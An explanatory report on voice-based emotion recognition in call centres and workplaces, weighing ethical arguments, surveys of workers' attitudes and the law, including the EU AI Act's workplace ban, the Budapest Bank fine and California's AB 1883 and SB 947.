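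Employers can fairly reply that service jobs required cheerfulness long before this software existed, and that a published standard may be easier to meet than a manager's changing preferences. But a manager hears only some calls, while software can score all of them. Greater accuracy could also make the pressure worse. Roemmich and colleagues found that workers may fake emotions to keep their real ones private. Faking would not work against a perfect detector, so an employer could demand that workers actually feel cheerful.

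Emotion monitoring can also increase the power employers already have over most of their employees, if it shows managers how employees feel but not the reverse. Knowing what people feel makes it easier to influence them. In a pay negotiation, for example, a manager who knew that an employee was afraid of losing their job could offer less. The best reply is that workers could use the information too. A union might use average scores for large teams to show that understaffing was exhausting agents. So the objection is strongest when employers control the data and can see individual scores.

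Employers may say that their staff agreed to the monitoring, but this defence has a problem:

1. Agreement justifies monitoring only if people can refuse without serious loss.
2. Employees who refuse may lose their jobs, and applicants may lose the chance of one.
3. So their agreement does not justify the monitoring.

Roemmich and colleagues make this argument about US workers, whose weak bargaining position may leave them unable to consent meaningfully. An employer could rightly reply that, by this standard, nobody consents to early shifts either. But early shifts are justified because the work requires them, not because employees signed a contract, and emotion scoring needs the same kind of justification. Consent would mean more if employees had to opt in and managers couldn't see who had. Customers can hang up, but few would guess that a notice about recording calls "for training" covered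 an analysis of their emotions.

### How workers see emotion monitoring

In *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues surveyed 395 US adults. Of these, 289 came from a sample designed to match the population by age, sex and race or ethnicity. The other 106 were people of colour, members of gender minorities or people with experience of mental illness. Respondents rated how comfortable they were with 28 scenarios, such as an employer analysing speech to diagnose mental illness early. They then described the benefits and risks in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes.

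| What respondents mentioned | Share |
|---|---|
| No benefit to them | 32% |
| Benefit: more support and awareness | 31% |
| Benefit: earlier detection of health problems | 16% |
| Benefit: better management of performance or workload | 15% |
| Benefit: a safer workplace | 11% |
| Benefit: less biased treatment | 3% |
| Risk: loss of privacy | 51% |
| Risk: unjust decisions, such as firing or denial of promotion | 33% |
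| Risk: more power for employers | 20% |
| Risk: worse performance at work | 8% |
| Risk: wrong conclusions about their health | 5% |

One respondent hoped a system might detect a relapse of obsessive-compulsive disorder early enough for them to act. Another expected that knowing about the analysis would itself harm their mental health. A third called employees' consent "largely illusory".

These percentages reflect only what people thought to mention, so the 3 per cent for less biased treatment doesn't mean everyone else trusted managers more than software. The scenarios described possible benefits but no risks, which may have made benefits easier to think of. Even so, ten times as many people mentioned privacy as mentioned wrong conclusions about their health. The researchers counted other kinds of error separately, but the difference suggests that better accuracy alone would not reassure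 many of these respondents.

Corvite and colleagues emphasise that 72 per cent of those who saw no benefit belonged to a marginalised group, but so did 83 per cent of those who expected more support. These figures therefore don't show that marginalised people were more sceptical.

In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi analysed ratings from the same survey project, using a representative sample of 300 people and another 385 from minority groups. The scenarios assumed confidentiality and consent, but people still generally judged them unfavourably. In the workplace, people were more favourable towards uses for safety and mental health support for groups, and less favourable towards medical diagnosis. The minority sample had greater privacy concerns but was more positive about uses that could improve access to support.

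Andalibi and Ingber later surveyed nearly 600 people about the use of emotion recognition in 11 settings. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025), comfort with the technology was low in every setting, though highest in health care. People of colour were generally more comfortable with it than white people, but not with its use in job interviews or public spaces.

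Most of these respondents were probably judging systems they had never knowingly used. By contrast, six of the 15 workers interviewed by Roemmich and colleagues knew that their employer used emotion AI. The interviewers asked the other nine to imagine that monitoring already present at work, such as cameras, could also detect emotions. To avoid leading people, they didn't use words such as "AI" or "surveillance" until the worker did. Participants saw emotion monitoring as a deep violation of privacy. Fifteen interviews can show what kinds of harm workers fear or experience, but not how common those harms are.

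Suppliers and patent applicants promise unbiased hiring and better performance and wellbeing, which are much the same things that workers fear the technology will damage. Andalibi's *Interactions* article summarises the studies of these promises, which covered 229 suppliers and the 86 patent applications that Boyd and Andalibi examined. The 14 job seekers in another study by Andalibi's group liked only the convenience of recording interviews remotely, which doesn't require emotion analysis.

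### What defenders can justify

In *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, Mohammad (2021) argues that emotion recognition could bring both enormous progress, for example in public health, and great harm. The case for it is strongest when it benefits the person whose voice it analyses. Someone in danger might get help sooner, or a worker might choose coaching before a difficult presentation.

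Accessibility is another good reason. Stark and Hoey discuss assistive technology for people with dementia that adapts to them emotionally as well as practically. An autistic person might want a second opinion on whether a colleague sounds annoyed. Someone with Parkinson's disease might want to know whether strangers are likely to hear sadness in their voice. Both questions are about how a voice sounds to others, and software is better placed to judge that than to judge what someone feels.

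Stark and Hutson dismiss accessibility as a justification because phrenologists, who judged character from the shape of the skull, also had ostensibly progressive motives. The comparison shows that good intentions aren't enough, but it doesn't show who is wronged when a disabled person chooses a tool, understands its limits and controls the results.

Monitoring for wellbeing is harder to defend, because detecting stress doesn't relieve it. Andalibi argues that such tools ignore the structural causes of workers' poor wellbeing. Products may also serve conflicting purposes. *My Boss the Computer* (2021) describes the Japanese company Empath's voice software, which reads moods both to increase efficiency and to monitor workers' wellbeing. A manager could respond to the same low score by offering a break or giving a warning.

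### A private tool, a crisis line and a promotion

An agent might run a voice emotion program on a personal device, using practice recordings that contain no customers. If the program rates the agent's voice as sharper late in the day, the agent can use this to decide when to take a break. This is acceptable even if the program is only moderately accurate, because the agent can ignore it and nobody else sees the scores. The agent still runs some risk of what *Don't go reading my emotions* calls alienation from one's own emotions, if they start trusting the program over their own sense of how they feel.

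The conclusion changes if the employer pays for the program and asks to see the agent's progress. The agent may then feel unable to refuse, and a bad score could affect their appraisal. A promise by the employer not to look at individual scores would help only if the supplier made it technically impossible for the employer to obtain them.

A crisis line has a stronger reason to analyse voices without asking each caller to opt in first, because someone could die during a delay. Suppose one caller in immediate danger is waiting with ten others. If the line answered calls in random order, it would answer an average of five people before that caller. If software ranked the endangered caller above each of the others 70 per cent of the time, the average would fall to three. But if that caller spoke in a flat voice and the figure dropped to 30 per cent, the average would rise to seven. The ranking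 would help most endangered callers only by making others in danger wait longer.

The privacy objection is weaker for a crisis line because callers want someone to know they are distressed. But *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare* describes emotion AI in mental health care as potentially unjust, so a good purpose isn't enough to justify using it. The line could justify ranking calls by tone of voice if a trial showed that people in danger reached a counsellor sooner, including people who sounded calm. It should also limit how long anyone can wait because of a low score, and let callers say they are in danger without having to sound distressed.

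More counsellors would be better than ranking callers, but a helpline that is short of staff still has to choose whom to answer first. Ranking would become unacceptable if callers with low scores were never answered, or if the helpline passed scores to the police or an insurer without an urgent need to protect someone. Callers might then hide their distress from the helpline.

A firm that uses tone to decide promotions has a much weaker case. The scores are poor evidence of performance, candidates can't easily dispute them, and those who object may have to give up the promotion. A perfect detector would remove the errors, but the firm would then reward people for having the right feelings. An excellent team leader might be bored, worried about a sick parent or privately annoyed with the company, and none of these would be a good reason to promote someone else.

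The firm might say that it only wants leaders who can calm upset customers. That requirement is legitimate, but it concerns candidates' behaviour rather than their feelings. Trained reviewers could assess it by listening to a sample of each candidate's calls, applying published criteria and asking about anything that sounded wrong. If the firm still wanted to use software, it would have to show that the score measured this skill fairly for different kinds of voice and improved on the reviewers' judgements. It would also have to let candidates demonstrate the skill in another way, without penalising those who did so. Using tone might then be defensible as a small part of the assessment, provided the firm made no claim about candidates' feelings.

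## Finding out what the law allows

Whether an organisation may score someone's voice depends on what the software uses to infer emotion, whose emotion it infers, in what setting and for what purpose. In the European Union, a call centre may score a customer's anger but generally not the anger of the agent on the same call.

### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data here means personal data that software extracts from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, including the voice. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, data is biometric only if it can identify the person, but the AI Act has no such condition. Acoustic measurements of an employee's voice can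 therefore count as biometric data under the AI Act even if nobody could recognise the employee from them.

The European Commission interprets "emotion" broadly in its February 2025 guidelines on the Act. Satisfaction and amusement count, as do anger and sadness, and a supplier can't avoid the rules by calling its output an "attitude". Software counts as recognising emotion if it uses a raised voice to classify the speaker as angry, but not if it only detects the raised voice. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions because they are physical states.

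Cogito's prompts to call-centre agents show how fine these distinctions can be. The speedometer, for fast talking, isn't emotion recognition, but the heart, for empathy, probably is. The coffee cup, for tiredness, is harder to classify. Tiredness is a physical state, but a tired voice can sound much like a bored one, and the guidelines say employers generally may not measure boredom.

The definition covers software that infers emotion from how someone types, but not software that infers it only from written text. The guidelines' example of written text is an article, but the same reasoning probably excludes software that receives only the transcript of a call. Software that analyses the audio is covered even if its output depends mostly on the words, as it does in many valence models.

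This distinction doesn't match the evidence on what reveals people's feelings. Transcripts were the better guide to contentment in the spoken-diary study, yet the guidelines would let an employer analyse transcripts of its agents' calls.

A court might not accept that the ban on inferring emotions at work excludes text, because the ban doesn't mention biometric data. The European Commission limits the ban to biometric data based on the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems, to keep it consistent with the other rules. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

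### The ban in workplaces and education

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition applies to both suppliers and the organisations that use their products.

The Act's recitals, which explain its reasons, list three serious doubts about the science: limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These closely resemble the three tests Barrett and colleagues applied to facial expressions. The same doubts apply to software that scores customers, but the Act allows it. The ban covers only work and education because employers and schools have so much power over the people they would be scoring. A supplier therefore can't avoid the ban by proving that its system is accurate.

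According to the European Commission, "workplace" includes recruitment and probation, and the ban protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. Employers may not use emotion recognition in a job interview or to monitor the emotional tone of a team's video calls. Schools and universities may not use the technology in admissions tests or to infer whether students are interested.

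The guidelines specifically prohibit call centres from using voice recognition to track employees' emotions, such as anger. They allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results don't go to anyone responsible for HR and can't affect the employee's assessment, promotion or working relationship. An employer could offer agents a private practice tool on these terms, but not a dashboard that shows supervisors who is improving.

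The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. Medical treatment has to involve a certified medical device. Looking for burnout or depression among staff remains illegal, as does general monitoring of stress or wellbeing. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer could monitor anxiety in someone handling dangerous chemicals if it had an explicit need and no less intrusive method would work, but it couldn't use the data to judge the person's performance. The guidelines also allow systems that assist autistic employees, for example by helping them understand colleagues' emotions.

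A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €70 million.

There seem to be no published fines for breaking the emotion ban so far, perhaps partly because enforcement is divided among many authorities. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (September 2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other sectors. Telemarketing is a sensible place to look for voice analysis, but an inspection doesn't mean that the agency found any.

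### Scoring customers in the EU

A company may use emotion recognition on customers, but it has two main sets of duties. It must tell them when it does so. The system is also "high-risk", a legal category whose requirements include managing risks, checking the quality of training data, keeping technical records and making human oversight possible.

In 2026, the EU postponed the second set of duties through an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The duties for this class of high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The stated reason was to have the necessary standards and support in place first (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026).

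The amendments left the workplace ban in force and did not postpone the duty to inform people, which took effect on 2 August 2026. They gave some suppliers longer to mark AI-generated content, but Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, says this delay doesn't apply to the other transparency duties. A call centre that analyses customers' emotions must therefore already tell them so, and a notice that it records calls "for training" would not be enough. The amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which may help suppliers test for differences between groups.

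Fines for breaching these duties are lower than those for breaking the ban. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to mark AI-generated content as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The same maximum applies to emotion recognition systems that breach the high-risk or transparency rules.

Most call recordings also contain the agent's voice, so a company has to keep the agent out of the analysis. The European Commission accepts that some systems will unavoidably capture employees, such as stadium security systems that also screen the guards. This doesn't break the ban if the system isn't aimed at the employees and the company ensures that it doesn't harm them. A call centre can usually avoid analysing agents by recording the two voices on separate channels and analysing only the customer's.

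The guidelines don't cover the case where the company then uses customers' anger to grade the agents. The software would infer customers' emotions, which the ban allows, but the consequences would fall on employees. The Act separately classifies software as high-risk if it evaluates workers' performance, so the employer would still have duties under the Act even if a court decided the ban didn't apply.

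### The Budapest Bank case

Data protection law restricted the scoring of customers before the AI Act existed. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €670,000, for analysing emotion in customer-service calls.

The bank recorded the calls, and software searched them for keywords and signs of the speaker's emotional state. The software ranked the calls to suggest which dissatisfied customers staff should ring back first. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. It said it wanted to monitor the quality of calls, prevent complaints and stop customers from leaving.

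The bank's privacy notice mentioned these aims only in general terms and didn't tell customers about the emotion analysis, so they had no real chance to object. The bank argued that it had a legitimate interest in the analysis, which under the GDPR can justify using personal data without consent. The authority rejected this because the bank had not properly weighed its interest against customers' rights. The bank had identified a high risk in its own impact assessment but had not adopted adequate safeguards.

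The bank was fined even though ringing back unhappy customers is a fairly harmless use of a score. A company that wants to score customers would be safer asking for consent at the start of the call and offering the same service to anyone who refuses. Complying with the AI Act alone would not protect it from a similar fine.

### California's ban on inferring employees' emotions

California's governor signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using a workplace surveillance tool "that uses artificial intelligence on employees" to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state. It also bans collecting neural data, which is measured from activity in the nervous system. The law doesn't set a starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws according to *California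 Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

California's law defines a surveillance tool as any system that collects, or helps collect, employees' data, communications, actions, biometrics or behaviour, other than through direct observation by a person. This is broader than the EU definition because the data need not be biometric. An employer that used AI to infer agents' moods from transcripts or chat messages would probably break California's law, even though the EU guidelines would allow it.

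The bill was much broader when a Senate labour committee considered it in July. The California Senate analysis describes that version, and the successive texts in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show what lawmakers changed.

| | Version before the July amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Workers, including independent contractors | Employees |
| Inferring emotion | Banned | Banned if the tool uses AI |
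| Inferences from the way someone walks | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Facial recognition used for discipline or firing | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Safety tools | Allowed if they didn't use AI to infer emotion | Allowed, without that condition |
| Lawsuits by workers | Allowed | Removed |

GovBuddy's summary of the law still describes several of the deleted provisions, so an employer should read the text itself.

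AB 1883 doesn't appear to cover applicants. It defines an employee as "a person employed by an employer" and never mentions candidates or hiring. The July version defined employers partly by their control over "access to work or job opportunities", but lawmakers dropped those words. A Californian employer can therefore probably score an applicant's tone without breaking AB 1883, but must stop once it hires the applicant.

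The safety exception is less clear. The law "does not prohibit an employer from using a workplace surveillance tool to ensure safety", and lawmakers removed the condition that the tool must not infer emotion. This suggests that an employer may infer emotion for safety reasons, but a court could decide that the exception covers only tools that don't infer emotion. The law also exempts work on aircraft, national security, space and defence, but only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or contract.

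Employers face a penalty of up to $500 for each violation, but the law doesn't define a violation. For a call centre with 200 agents, the maximum would be $100,000 if each agent counted as one violation, or $4 million for a single day if each scored call counted and every agent took 40 calls. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law and may also ask a court to order an employer to stop. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* confirms that lawmakers removed employees' right to sue, but the law still has a clause allowing an employee to recover the penalty, so courts may have to settle this question too.

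### What SB 947 adds

California's governor signed SB 947 on the same day. It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human decisions. The enacted text does not mention predicting or inferring emotional states (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). The version that first passed the Senate would have banned systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do, according to *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The final law has a much narrower rule against predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and punishing them for it.

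SB 947 could still affect voice analysis. It bars employers from using such software to infer an employee's protected status, which includes mental disability, so a product that flags depression from an employee's voice would probably be illegal. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on such software to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on the software, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must notify the employee and, on request, describe the data used.

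These rules would apply to a score for talking speed, which AB 1883 doesn't ban. But they don't require an independent review. The reviewer may use the same data that produced the score, and doesn't have to listen to a recording before seeing the software's result. The rules don't cover hiring or promotion.

### The arguments over the California ban

Unions argued that emotion recognition could misread cultural differences and wrongly label some people's speech "aggressive". In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), the California Federation of Labor Unions cited the use of Cogito's software on call-centre workers at MetLife and Humana, and said supervisors received reports showing which workers had been prompted most often.

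Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, added that California's consumer privacy law doesn't protect people who work for public bodies or smaller companies. It also argued that employers could achieve the legitimate aims of such monitoring in other ways.

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, replied that a complete ban would prevent useful applications, such as detecting unsafe driving, shouting or calls for help, and inappropriate behaviour towards customers. They suggested limiting how employers use the results, especially against employees, instead of banning the inference. Local governments worried that the bill would affect ordinary security cameras, identity badges and messaging software.

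The final wording deals with many of these practical objections. Software can detect a shout or an insult without inferring that the speaker is angry, and a camera or badge reader doesn't break the law just by collecting data. The business groups' proposed ban on using scores for discipline would have prevented the worst consequences of errors. But employers could still have collected information about employees' feelings, and an employee might have found it hard to prove that a score had influenced a manager.

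### Britain, Illinois and discrimination law

Britain has no equivalent to the EU ban. In October 2022 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations to assess the risks before using technology that analyses emotion. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said such systems might not work yet, "or indeed ever". The regulator was particularly concerned about discrimination and said it had not yet seen emotion analysis that complied with data protection law. The warning did not make the technology illegal, but an employer that ignored it would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

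Discrimination law can apply wherever a voice score affects someone's job. Under Britain's Equality Act, a hiring test that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Korean nurse applying for a job in Manchester might have a claim if the software gave lower scores to people of her nationality. Employers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which could mean an interview without voice scoring for an applicant with Parkinson's disease.

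In the US, the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts hiring tests that tend to screen out disabled people unless the test is job-related and necessary for the business. It also bans medical examinations before a job offer, and software that claims to detect depression from the voice might count as one. Differences in selection rates by race or sex can support a separate discrimination claim. Under the four-fifths guideline, a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a rough warning sign.

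California's civil rights regulations apply these principles to voice analysis. Since October 2025, they have stated that software analysing an applicant's tone of voice may discriminate, and that employers may need to offer disabled applicants an alternative. This partly fills the gap that AB 1883 leaves for applicants, but an applicant would have to show discrimination, not just that the employer had inferred an emotion.

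Illinois regulates some voice data through its Biometric Information Privacy Act. A company needs written consent before it collects a "voiceprint", and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. An ordinary recording isn't a voiceprint, but the measurements software takes from it may count as one if they could identify the speaker, which is difficult to determine. In 2022 a federal judge allowed a claim of this kind to proceed against McDonald's over automated drive-through ordering.

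An emotion system that stores a profile of each agent's normal voice would carry more risk under this law than one that scores a call and deletes the measurements. The profile can make scores more accurate, so a supplier may have to give up some accuracy to reduce its legal risk.

### Four cases under EU and Californian law

The table assumes that the software analyses sound and that no special exemption applies.

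| Use | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring an applicant's tone for emotion | Banned | Not covered by AB 1883, but discrimination and privacy laws apply |
| Scoring an agent's emotions for an appraisal | Banned | Banned from 1 January 2027 |
| Scoring a customer's emotions | Allowed with notice and a legal basis under the GDPR, with high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Probably allowed if the software doesn't analyse the agent |
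| Detecting a driver's fatigue | Not emotion recognition, so outside the ban | Probably allowed |

A job applicant in California may be able to find out about the score. According to the California Senate analysis, the state's consumer privacy law covers job applicants and gives people the right to see, correct and delete data a company holds about them, including inferences about their characteristics. The law applies only to certain for-profit companies, such as those with annual revenue above $25 million.

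It is unclear whether California's AB 1883 protects customers, because it refers to the emotional state of "an individual", not of an employee. A system that records an agent's conversation could count as a surveillance tool even if it scores only the customer. But the ban concerns AI used "on employees", so the more natural reading is that it doesn't protect customers. California also requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to the recording.

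Rules that allow a system to detect fatigue don't also allow it to infer emotions. Suppose a delivery company installs software that listens to drivers and recommends a break when they sound tired. If the software also labels drivers "irritable", it is inferring an emotion. To rely on the EU's safety exception, the company would have to show that it needed this information to protect life or health and had no less intrusive way to do so. The exception would no longer apply if a manager used the labels in an appraisal.
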